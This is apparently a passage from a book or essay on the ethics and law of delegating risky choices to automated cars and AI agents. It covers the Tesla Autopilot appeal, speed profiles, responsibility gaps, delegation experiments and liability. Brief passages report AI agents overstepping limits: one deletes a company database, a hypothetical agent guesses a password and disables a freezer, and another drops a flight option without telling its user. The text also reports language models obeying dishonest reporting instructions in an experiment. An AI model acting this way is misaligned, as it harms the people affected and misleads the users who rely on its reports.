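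Punitive damages make up much of the judgment against Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues that Florida law rules them out here because Tesla followed industry standards, tried to reduce misuse and was less at fault than McGee. It also argues that, even if Florida law allowed them, the Constitution would limit them to the amount of Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, limit the punitive damages to three times that share.

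| Possible result of the appeal | Tesla would pay |
|---|---|
| Judgment upheld in full | $243 million |
| Punitive damages cut to three times Tesla's compensatory share | about $170 million |
| Punitive damages cut to the same amount as that share | about $85 million |
| No punitive damages | $43 million |
| Judgment reversed in Tesla's favour | $0 |

The two sides agreed before trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, but they disagree about whether to multiply only Tesla's share or the whole $129 million. The plaintiffs would multiply the whole amount, which would make the limit $387 million and let the award stand.

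By early December 2026 no decision had been reported, and the Chamber's case page listed the appeal as pending. Tesla has meanwhile settled other cases, including one in June 2026 over a pedestrian's death involving its more advanced Full Self-Driving system, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

The same dispute has arisen over a crash in Katy, Texas, in which a Tesla Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman (Stan 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That finding helps Tesla on causation, but it doesn't affect whether the victim accepted the risk, since she was in her own home.

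### Mad Max and the rolling stop

McGee exceeded his car's limit by pressing a pedal. Newer Teslas let the driver choose from a menu how aggressively the car drives. In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called Mad Max to Full Self-Driving, a system that steers, brakes and changes lanes but requires the driver to supervise. According to Tesla's release notes, Mad Max drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry, the next fastest profile. Slower profiles include Chill and Sloth.

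Reuters reported that month that some drivers had described cars in Mad Max mode exceeding posted speed limits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, said it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information. It added that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving the vehicle and obeying traffic laws. That statement doesn't settle whether a company may sell a setting that tends to break the speed limit.

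NHTSA had been firmer about an earlier Tesla setting, which let some cars testing Full Self-Driving roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if they detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Drivers had to turn the setting on, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by it. After meeting with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022 and disabled the setting with a software update. It didn't matter that drivers had chosen the setting, because the law requires cars to stop for the sake of other people.

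A speed profile is a risk setting, and some of the risk falls on people outside the car. If a menu describes the profiles by speed and lane changes, Marcus can judge how soon he might arrive, but not how much more danger he would create for a cyclist.

### How much more risk people accept by choice

The American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how differently people treat chosen and imposed risks. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared deaths per hour of exposure with each activity's estimated benefit in dollars. He concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary risks that brought the same benefit.

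In 1975, Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalyzed the data behind Starr's famous figure and found that the results depended heavily on how the analyst handled the numbers. Starr's method also assumes that people have accepted any risk they live with, but a family beside a power station may have had no way to stop it being built.

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic group, to rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Participants generally thought existing risks were too high, but they would tolerate greater risks from more beneficial activities. Their ratings of how voluntary a risk was correlated with their ratings of other qualities, including dread, familiarity and control. People may therefore object to an involuntary risk partly because it is also frightening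 or could kill many people at once.

This research undermines Starr's number more than it undermines the distinction between chosen and imposed risks. Even if people disliked both equally, Marcus would still need a justification for endangering the cyclist that he doesn't need for endangering himself.

### When may someone impose a risk?

Nobody can ask every pedestrian for permission, and a rule against imposing any risk would end driving. So philosophers have looked for a way to justify imposing some risks that doesn't depend on each person's consent.

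A numerical example helps to compare their accounts. Suppose a faster profile saves Marcus four minutes a trip and adds a one-in-ten-million chance of killing somebody outside his car. Over 500 trips a year, he saves about 33 hours and adds a 1-in-20,000 chance of a death. If 100,000 drivers in a city of two million do the same, they will kill about five more people a year. If the risk is spread evenly, each resident's chance of being killed rises by 1 in 400,000 a year.

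In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described rights as boundaries around a person that others may not cross without consent. He saw that risk complicates this view, because almost any act has some tiny chance of crossing a boundary. Society could forbid a risky act, allow it if whoever does it pays for any harm that results, or allow it if they pay everyone exposed, whether or not harm results.

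Paying only for actual harm works badly for Marcus's profile, because he can't compensate someone he has killed. It is at least possible to calculate a payment for everyone exposed to the risk. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, so each resident would be owed about $33 a year. Marcus's share would be about $660, or $20 for each hour he saved. Many drivers would switch back to the slower profile at that price. But paying residents doesn't mean they have consented, and a resident might refuse the $33.

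Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity may owe something to those they disadvantage. One of his examples is a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive in a society where nearly everyone else does. Drivers who lose access to Mad Max would have only a weak claim of this kind, since they could still drive and everyone else would face the same rule.

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher argued that victims should recover damages for harm from a nonreciprocal risk, one greater in degree and different in kind from the risks they impose in return. A pilot who crashes onto a house has imposed such a risk, because the people inside did not endanger the pilot, whereas two pilots who collide in the air have endangered each other about equally.

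Cars on ordinary settings impose roughly equal risks on each other, so Marcus's faster profile makes the risks unequal. If every driver chose it, drivers would again impose equal risks on each other, but the risks would be higher. The cyclist would still impose almost no risk on any of them. Fletcher's account therefore gives her a strong claim to compensation, but it helps less in deciding what to allow, because two drivers racing each other impose equal risks and neither should be racing.

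Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act's permissibility depends on whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. Scanlon compares the objections of individuals and does not add up small benefits to many people. The city's fast drivers would together save about 380 years annually, while five deaths would take away 200 years of life, at 40 years each. Someone who added up the time would favour the faster profile, but a contractualist would say that no driver's complaint about losing 33 hours could match a complaint about being killed.

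But contractualists disagree about when to assess the complaints. Beforehand, nobody knows who will die, and each resident can complain only of a 1-in-400,000 risk, which some would gladly accept to save 33 hours. Afterwards, five people have died, and their complaints outweigh any driver's. In his book, Scanlon leaned against discounting a harm because it was unlikely.

In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends judging risks by people's prospects beforehand rather than by what happens to them afterwards. In one of his cases, a million children will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with some paralysis. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full protection but otherwise fails, so about 1,000 will die. Every child has good reason beforehand to want the second vaccine, but judging afterwards would rule it out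 because of those deaths. Judging afterwards could also rule out ordinary driving, unless the rule is that people may impose risks as long as they take reasonable care.

Frick's case is persuasive partly because each child who bears the risk also gets the benefit. In Marcus's case, the cyclist bears a risk but Marcus gets the 33 hours. The risk also varies between residents. A crossing guard on a busy commuter road might face 50 times the average, an added risk of 1 in 8,000 a year. She could reasonably reject the faster profile even before anyone is hurt. Her objection would be much weaker if Marcus were allowed to use it only when driving somebody to hospital.

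None of these approaches fully explains what Marcus does wrong on days when he hits nobody. John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), argues that imposing a risk can diminish a person's autonomy even if no harm follows. He holds that an autonomous life requires a range of acceptable options, and that imposing a risk removes safe ones, much as setting a trap on someone's path does even if she walks around it. A climber who chooses a dangerous route, by contrast, is exercising her autonomy.

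One objection to Oberdiek's account is that the cyclist may never know about Marcus's profile and may ride as before, so it is hard to say which option she has lost, especially when the added risk is so small. The account is more convincing when many drivers choose profiles like his and people notice. If parents stop letting their children walk to school because traffic has become more aggressive, the children have lost a real freedom, even in a year without accidents.

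Marcus could also reply that if his car drives more safely than he does, even on its fastest profile, he has made the cyclist safer by letting it drive. That could be true, and it would be a good reason to permit automated driving. But it would not justify the fastest profile, because he could make her safer still by choosing a slower one and arriving four minutes later.

### A dial for who gets hurt

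Some proposals would let users decide whom a car protects when it can't avoid a crash. *The Ethical Knob* (2017), by Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, describes a dial that runs from altruist, which favours people outside the car, through impartial to egoist, which favours the passengers. The car would combine the chosen setting with its estimates of how likely each person is to be hurt.

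Suppose the car can stay on course, with a 60% chance of killing a pedestrian, or swerve into a wall, with a 40% chance of killing its only passenger. A car that gives both lives equal weight swerves. If the passenger has set the dial to count their own life double, the car compares 60% with 2 × 40% = 80% and stays on course.

Contissa and colleagues are partly responding to a legal problem. Many legal systems excuse a person who harms someone else to save their own life in an emergency. The excuse fits a programmer badly, because a programmer who makes the same choice in an office is in no danger. The dial gives the choice to the passenger, whose life may be at stake. But the passenger also chooses calmly, perhaps months before the crash, with time to think about the pedestrian. An excuse for people who swerve in panic doesn't obviously cover a passenger who chose a selfish setting in advance.

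In *Autonomous Cars* (2017), Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue for one mandatory setting. They think individual choice would produce a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. The invented figures below illustrate this structure, using one person's yearly chance of dying in such a crash, in deaths per million.

| That person's setting | Everyone else chooses impartial | Everyone else chooses egoist |
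|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 2 | 4 |
| Egoist | 1 | 3 |

Switching to the egoist setting lowers a person's own risk by one in a million, whatever others do. But if everybody switches, each person's risk rises from two to three in a million. People who would happily choose the impartial setting may still switch because they don't want to be the only ones making the sacrifice. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require a setting that minimises the total risk, since this is in everyone's interest.

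Survey evidence makes their prediction plausible. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers.

The main objection to a uniform setting is that it overrides reasonable disagreement. Jason Millar thought that Jane should control her own defibrillator, and he has similarly argued that passengers should decide how a car treats them in a fatal dilemma. Thoma's point that reasonable people differ about risk supports that view. "Minimising total risk" is itself a moral position, and people who accept it may still disagree about how to count injuries or whether a child's life should weigh more.

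The mandatory setting might not benefit everyone, either. A person who travels only in a heavy, well-protected car and rarely walks might be safer if every car were set to put its own passengers first. But that would put pedestrians, who have no dial, at greater risk. The risk to pedestrians is the best argument for regulation, and it doesn't depend on the prisoner's dilemma. Millar's argument was strong for Jane because the device was in her own chest, but it is much weaker for a setting that decides whether a pedestrian dies.

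In Germany, a government ethics commission concluded in 2017 that people who create the risks of travel must not sacrifice people who are not involved. A 2021 German law requires the accident-avoidance systems in autonomous vehicles to give human life the highest priority and forbids weighing one life against another by personal characteristics.

A law could leave some room for personal choice by setting a minimum level of protection for other people. Passengers travelling alone could choose to protect others more than the law requires, at their own risk, but not less. The same approach would suit speed profiles, which probably matter more, since a car sets its speed on every trip but rarely has to choose whom to hit. Marcus could always select Sloth, but he could not select a profile too fast to meet the legal minimum of care, even if he accepted the danger to himself.

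## Who is morally responsible after delegation

Suppose Marcus sets his self-driving car to its fastest driving profile, and it hits a cyclist and breaks her leg. Marcus wasn't steering, the engineers who trained the car had never heard of him or the cyclist, and there is little point in blaming a car. Some philosophers conclude that in cases like this, nobody deserves as much blame as the harm seems to warrant.

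### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, used similar reasoning about weapons that choose their own targets. Combined, their argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. The user of a learning machine lacks that control and foresight over what it does in a particular case.
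3. So do the people who made it.
4. Blaming the machine itself makes no sense.
5. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody to blame.

The first premise fits the way people usually assign blame for machines. If someone uses a candle properly and still burns down the house, Matthias holds that person responsible, because everybody knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

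Learning machines don't fit this pattern. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn from the building's traffic. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Nobody in the building gave a wrong command. The manufacturer can say that the lifts had changed their own settings since installation, so it could no longer predict what they would do. The wait wasn't a defect in the usual sense either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

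Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they couldn't predict what it would do after learning from experience. The commanding officer ordered the mission but not the killing of prisoners. Punishing the aircraft seems meaningless. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because an army owes it to the people it kills and their relatives that somebody answers for the deaths.

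Requiring a person's approval doesn't always solve the problem. Sparrow describes fighter pilots who decide whether to fire based on icons that software has marked as friend or foe. If the software marks a friend as a foe, the pilot makes the final decision on false information. Ana would be in a similar position if she approved a ticket after her agent had discarded the direct flight without telling her.

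### How much foresight blame requires

Matthias argues in a footnote that it doesn't help to assign responsibility if users and makers can predict these machines statistically but can't predict each act. For example, knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance guarantees nothing about a particular lift.

A user can be morally responsible for a harm without being able to predict exactly what will happen. Someone who drops bricks from a roof into a busy street is to blame if one hits somebody, even though they can't predict whom they will hit, or whether they will hit anyone. They only need to know, or be in a position to know, that dropping bricks risks that kind of injury. A risk setting that states the odds and the possible harm gives the user this knowledge.

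An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the people those shells kill. Sparrow allows that this reasoning may apply to a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but not to one that really chooses its own targets.

The argument then depends on how independent the machine is. If it pursues a goal that people gave it, but in a way they didn't foresee, the comparison with artillery is fairly good. If it had goals of its own and understood why killing prisoners is wrong, people could reasonably blame the machine. The responsibility gap exists only when a machine is too independent for its users to answer for it but can't answer for itself. Sparrow expects advanced weapons to be like this. Ana's agent is far less independent. It bought a cheap ticket because she had asked it to keep the cost down.

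Clatterbuck and colleagues describe four levels of responsibility that help to classify today's AI agents. At the first, a driver who has a seizure and crashes into a bank causes damage without intending anything. At the second, a child who helps to rob the bank, thinking it is a game, intends the act but doesn't understand the reason for it. At the third, an older child may know that the robbery is meant to get money but not understand why stealing is wrong. Only someone at the fourth level, who also understands why it is wrong, is fully accountable. In 2024, they thought language models reached the third level at most, and doubted even that.

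Models have since become much better at discussing ethics, but that doesn't show that blame would mean anything to them. Tigard (2021) argues in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* that people can hold machines responsible in some ways. Even if that is right, an apology from the car would probably mean little to the cyclist.

### Supervising a joint activity

The philosopher Sven Nyholm objects that these arguments wrongly treat the machine as acting alone. In his example, which Clatterbuck and colleagues adopt, an adult and a child rob a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery and would give orders if anything went wrong. Most or all of the blame belongs to the adult. Nyholm thinks automated cars and weapons are like the child, because they pursue goals that people set, and people can stop or change them. On this view, people are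 clearly responsible, and the remaining question is which of them is most responsible.

Moral responsibility after delegation depends on who supervises the AI. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck. Autopilot relied on the driver to watch the road and take over. The same year, a Google test car hit a bus. Google's engineers monitored and updated that car, and the company accepted some of the responsibility. With a consumer AI agent, the user typically sets the goal and the company largely determines how the agent pursues it. So if the agent chooses a bad way to reach a reasonable goal, we should first consider whether the company is responsible.

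But Nyholm's reply is convincing only if the supervisor can monitor the AI and intervene. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and nobody could have intervened in the nine seconds it took the agent at PocketOS to delete the database.

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg had a human supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez. According to early reports, Vasquez had been watching a video on her phone. Clatterbuck and colleagues recount her reply that she was only listening to her personal phone, as company policy allowed, and was looking at her work phone. Federal investigators concluded in 2019 that her personal phone had distracted her, but also criticised Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and for doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

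Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for failures that other people designed into it. Vasquez may well have deserved some blame, but her being alone in the car didn't make Uber's managers any less blameworthy.

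### Blame for deciding to delegate

Even a user who can't supervise a machine has usually chosen to use it. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is to blame for the crash because he chose to drink before driving. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that delegation never reduces a person's responsibility. On this view, hospital managers who let software divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves.

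That goes too far if responsibility means blame. The drunk driver deserves blame because drinking before driving was a bad decision given what he knew. If the hospital managers had tested the software carefully and had good reason to think it would divide the money better than they could, using it was a good decision, even if it later made a serious mistake. They would still have to explain what happened and put it right.

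If everybody acted carefully, there may be nobody to blame, but that is also true of many ordinary accidents. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm while radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost.

A responsibility gap is more troubling when the harm looks like a wrong rather than an accident. Clatterbuck and colleagues use a definition that allows for partial gaps, where people bear some responsibility but no one bears as much as it seems right to hold people to account for. If a hundred engineers each made a small, excusable mistake and the result was a massacre, each would deserve a little blame, but that would seem far too little to the victims' families.

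*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) suggests that when no one is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, someone could volunteer to be. A person of high standing would sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon did, in exchange for the prestige of the office. This could give the families of those killed someone who must explain the deaths, resign and apologise. It couldn't make a careful general as blameworthy as a careless one, because signing doesn't change what the general knew or did. An AI company whose terms make users responsible for everything their agent does is asking them for a similar blank check, but offers no prestige in return.

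### What developers owe

Developers have to take care even though they can't foresee everything an agent will do. Clatterbuck and colleagues start from *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman fell ill after finding what appeared to be a snail in her ginger beer. The House of Lords held that manufacturers must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to the people who use their products. Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers of AI agents have a similar moral duty, although it is harder to say what it requires.

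Deciding what counts as harm is difficult. An adviser might put a cautious saver's pension into a risky investment that pays off. The adviser still harmed her if her attitude to risk matters in itself. If it matters only for its results, the adviser harmed her only if the danger of a loss was unreasonable.

A developer can fail in this duty through negligence or recklessness. The company behind Ana's agent would be negligent if it never tested how often the agent booked tight connections, and reckless if it knew that the agent booked them far too often and released it anyway.

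Clatterbuck and colleagues say that to avoid negligence, developers must test agents extensively, including with different attitudes to risk, and should give users the results. The unpredictability of learning machines, which supports the gap argument, is therefore also a reason to expect more testing, and a developer that skipped the tests can't use its ignorance as an excuse.

It is harder to say how much known risk is too much. Driving 30 mph over the limit may be clearly reckless, but 15 mph over is borderline, and Clatterbuck and colleagues offer no general rule for agents. A developer that tested thoroughly, fixed what it reasonably could and told users about the remaining danger may not be to blame when that danger causes harm, so the duty of care closes many alleged responsibility gaps but not all.

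The duty also covers people who never use the product. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is very averse to the risk of being late. Her car calculates that driving 30 mph over the limit gives her the best chance of arriving on time, so her caution about being late leads it to drive recklessly. Unless she was warned that the setting could do this, the developer bears most of the blame, because it could have foreseen the problem and limited the car's speed.

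Developers also decide how much supervision to ask of users, which can make users look more responsible than they are. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that some strategies protect a developer from legal liability but are morally risky. Approval prompts are an example. If a company knows that people stop reading them after the first fifty, adding another doesn't make the company less blameworthy.

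### Gaps that may be welcome

The legal scholar John Danaher thinks people should leave some responsibility gaps open. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which a person fails somebody whatever they do. Suppose a doctor can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. She may have a good reason to save the younger one and still feel for years that she wronged the other. People may condemn her, although she had no good option.

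Society can hand tragic choices to someone else, but then that person has to bear them. Danaher's example is content moderators, who look at disturbing posts so that other people don't have to. As far as anyone knows, a machine can make such choices without distress. But Danaher argues that delegating to a machine relieves people only if they accept the responsibility gap and don't trace the blame back to whoever delegated the choice. He limits the argument to choices that really are tragic and systems that people have good reason to trust. If a system causes unexpected harm, a public insurance fund could compensate the victims.

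Companies could abuse this argument by describing ordinary cost-cutting as a tragic choice. Danaher accepts that danger and wants open discussion before anyone delegates such a decision. But the grieving relatives Sparrow describes want to know why someone died as well as whom to blame. A hospital that used an AI system to spare its doctors guilt could still have to explain why it did so and how the system ranked the patients. Danaher gives a good reason to blame people less for tragic choices, but a much weaker one for excusing them from explaining those choices.

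Most of the risky choices that people delegate aren't tragic, because at least one option fails no one. Someone choosing between two airline tickets has such an option, and so did Marcus, who could have spared the cyclist by arriving four minutes later.

### What a risk setting does to blame

Soltanzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*, argue that letting users choose a machine's priorities can narrow the gap. Otherwise, a learned program decides what to protect in a crash, and its decisions may look random. A user who chooses the priorities beforehand has some of the control that, according to the gap argument, is missing.

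Soltanzadeh and colleagues compare these settings to ultrasound scans, which gave expectant parents decisions that earlier parents never faced. The comparison suggests that settings can create responsibility as well as assign it. A driver who sees a safer profile and ignores it bears some responsibility that a driver with no choice of profile does not.

Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, objects that an ethics setting at best "punts responsibility from manufacturer to customer". This objection is fair when a company uses the setting as an excuse. But there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide between them, so Marcus can deserve blame for choosing the fastest profile without reducing the company's blame for offering it.

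A standard example from tort law suggests that Marcus doesn't have to answer for everything his car does on that profile. An adult hands a child a loaded gun, and the child drops it and breaks a toe. The adult was careless because the gun might go off, but isn't liable for the broken toe because it has nothing to do with that danger. The fastest profile is dangerous because it leaves less time to stop. If the car hit the cyclist because its camera failed to detect her, and it would have been going the same speed on any profile, her injury didn't result from the risk Marcus chose.

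If the extra speed broke the cyclist's leg, he has to answer to her for the injury as well as for choosing the profile. If he were answerable only for the choice, she would have no stronger complaint against him than anyone else who was on the road that morning.

So a user is to blame for a harm if the setting they chose raised the chance of that kind of harm, they knew or should have known this, and they had no good enough reason to choose it. If Marcus had been rushing someone to hospital, he might not be to blame even if the extra speed caused the crash.

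It can be hard to know whether the setting made a difference. The earlier example supposed that the fastest profile adds a one-in-ten-million chance per trip of killing someone outside the car. Suppose the slower profile already carries a two-in-ten-million chance. Then if someone dies on a trip with the fastest profile, the chance that the person would have lived on the slower one is:

1 ÷ (2 + 1) ≈ 33%

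Marcus would certainly be responsible for adding the risk, but probably not for the death, unless the car's records showed that speed had caused it.

The wording of the setting matters too. If the profile said only "high risk", Marcus would know that it was dangerous but not how or to whom. He would deserve less blame for a kind of harm the label gave him no reason to expect, and the company would deserve more. But if he avoided the explanation because he suspected he wouldn't like it, his ignorance would be a poor excuse.

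### Two drivers with the same setting

Ruth lives next door to Marcus, has the same car and uses the same profile for the same reason, but she has never hit anyone. The only difference between them is that a cyclist was in Marcus's way, yet he may seem more to blame.

Philosophers call it moral luck when how much we blame someone depends partly on chance. Thomas Nagel, in an essay collected in *Mortal Questions* (1979), describes a driver who neglects to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child appears, he will have only minor negligence to regret. Yet he doesn't control whether a child appears, and most people think it unfair to blame someone for what they can't control.

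Michael Zimmerman argues in *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002) that a person can be responsible for more things without being more blameworthy. On this view, Marcus is responsible for his choice and a broken leg, while Ruth is responsible only for her choice, but they are equally blameworthy because they made the same choice with the same knowledge.

A risk setting makes this view easier to accept. People usually know little about the risks their neighbours take until somebody gets hurt, so they judge by the harm. But the carmaker records who chose the fastest profile. In the earlier example, 100,000 drivers chose it and about five more people died each year. If Zimmerman is right, all 100,000 deserve the same blame for that choice, and it would be unfair to blame mainly the few whose cars killed someone.

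Marcus and Ruth still have different duties after the crash. Bernard Williams observed that a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel differently from any onlooker, and that people would think less of him if he didn't. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. Marcus should apologise to the cyclist and ask what she needs, but it would be odd for Ruth to do so. If Ruth learns that speed caused the crash and keeps the same profile, though, she becomes more blameworthy.

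### How people behave when they delegate

Delegation can also change what people are willing to ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying, up to a total of 60 cents.

Some of the 597 people in the first study reported the rolls themselves. The others had to delegate the reports to a simple program. One group told it what to report for each possible roll. Another group trained it by choosing one of three sets of examples, which were honest, somewhat dishonest or completely dishonest. A third group set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it, and about half did. The results were nearly the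 same:

| How the participant made the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the program a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose examples to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

The figure for the dial needs some care because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. People setting it at random would have been classed as honest about 14% of the time, and someone who moved it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But Köbis and colleagues found the same overall pattern in the size of the reported rolls, so this classification doesn't explain the whole difference.

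Köbis and colleagues think the dial and the examples let people profit from a lie without explicitly asking for it. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program, while someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" can't avoid seeing what they are asking for. The less explicit methods don't make people innocent, since in a separate check most people correctly predicted what a program trained on each set of examples would do.

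The experiment tested lying for small sums, so it doesn't show how people choose risks. But many risk settings resemble the experiment's dial. A driver can pick a profile called Mad Max without having to say "exceed the speed limit near cyclists". If drivers had to set how far above the limit the car may go, some would probably choose a lower speed, and the others would find it harder to claim they hadn't known it would speed.

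Choosing an agent by its record can have the same effect. Participants in another experiment could check how each agent had reported earlier rolls, and then picked one. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. Published track records would help Ana avoid an agent that takes too many risks, but would also help a reckless user find one.

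When people typed instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for any cheating, and in the die-roll task they asked machines for no more of it than they asked of people. About half the human agents refused to cheat fully when told to, even though they earned more by obeying. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%, though these models are now old and newer ones may refuse more often. A human assistant who obeys a dishonest order shares the blame for it, so a person who gives the order to a machine instead has no human agent to share it with.

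### Who gets the blame

People delegated to each other to avoid responsibility long before they could delegate to machines. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber had participants either decide how much money to share with a stranger or hire an agent to decide for them. The strangers received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants didn't have to order a selfish split, because they could hire an agent who would make one.

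Delegating also protected people from punishment. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher put participants in groups of four. The first person could choose a fair split, with five points for everyone, or an unfair one, with nine points each for the first two people and one each for the other two. The first person could also pass the choice to the second. One of the other two could then pay to take points from anyone else in the group. When the first person delegated and the second chose the unfair split, the second received most of the punishment and the first received little.

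That may sometimes be fair, because the second person could have chosen differently. But Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman found a similar shift in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (2013), where the intermediary had only unfair options. Participants punished an intermediary who couldn't have produced a fair result, and were more lenient toward the person who had ruled one out. The blame people assign can therefore differ sharply from the blame anyone deserves.

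Delegating to a machine may protect people from punishment better than delegating to another person. In a laboratory experiment for *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found that decision-makers who delegated to a machine escaped punishment more easily, even though their choice to delegate was no more excusable.

With cars, people can be biased against the user. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car under shared control killed a pedestrian. When only the driver or only the machine had made an error, people put more blame on the one that had erred. When both had, they blamed the machine less than the driver. The results may differ from those of the laboratory games because people expect a driver to step in, whereas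 the participants in the games had handed over the whole decision.

The jury in *Benavides* also assigned more fault to the driver than to Tesla, but it had weeks of evidence about what each had done, so its verdict alone doesn't show the same bias. Awad and colleagues worry that juries in general will react too weakly to automated cars' failings, and that leaving safety standards to juries could let badly designed cars stay on the road.

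## How the law divides the loss

A jury can divide a loss only among those the law allows it to hold liable, who in *Benavides* were a driver and a carmaker. When an AI agent causes harm, the injured person usually has to show that the user was careless, that the user is liable for the agent as an employer is for staff, or that the developer sold a defective product. If all of these claims fail, the injured person bears the loss.

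### The careless user

Suppose Bea, a bakery owner, asks her AI agent to find out what local cold-storage warehouses charge. The agent guesses a password at one warehouse to read its price list and accidentally switches off a freezer, spoiling $200,000 worth of food.

The cold store could sue Bea for negligence. It would have to show that a reasonably careful owner would not have given the agent this task, or would have restricted it more tightly. Bea would probably win if she was using a popular agent on its normal settings, but would probably lose if she had kept using an agent that had broken into other systems before. California's AB 316 would stop her from arguing that the agent caused the harm autonomously, but the cold store would still have to prove that she was careless.

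In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues that negligence law is poorly suited to cases where people rely on AI, because liability depends on what the user could have foreseen, and users often can't foresee when the AI will go wrong. A court could ask a more general question, such as whether Bea could foresee that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. But the developer could foresee that too, so the answer doesn't help divide the fault between them.

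### Why agency law is a poor fit

Under agency law, which governs people who act for others, an employer must pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the law treated Bea's agent as a careless employee, she could owe the cold store $200,000. If it treated the agent as an independent contractor, she generally would not, because a person who hires a contractor chooses the result and leaves the method to the contractor.

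*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the standard American definition of agency, under which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Software can't consent. It also has no money, so a rule that makes agents personally liable for exceeding their authority would be useless against it.

Kolt still finds agency law useful for identifying what can go wrong. An agent may know more than its user, have wide discretion, or serve someone else's interests. For example, a user might tell an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a shopping website, without saying which methods are off limits or when the agent should report back. People normally control human agents by rewarding, monitoring and penalising them. Kolt doubts these methods will work well on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and on a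 huge scale.

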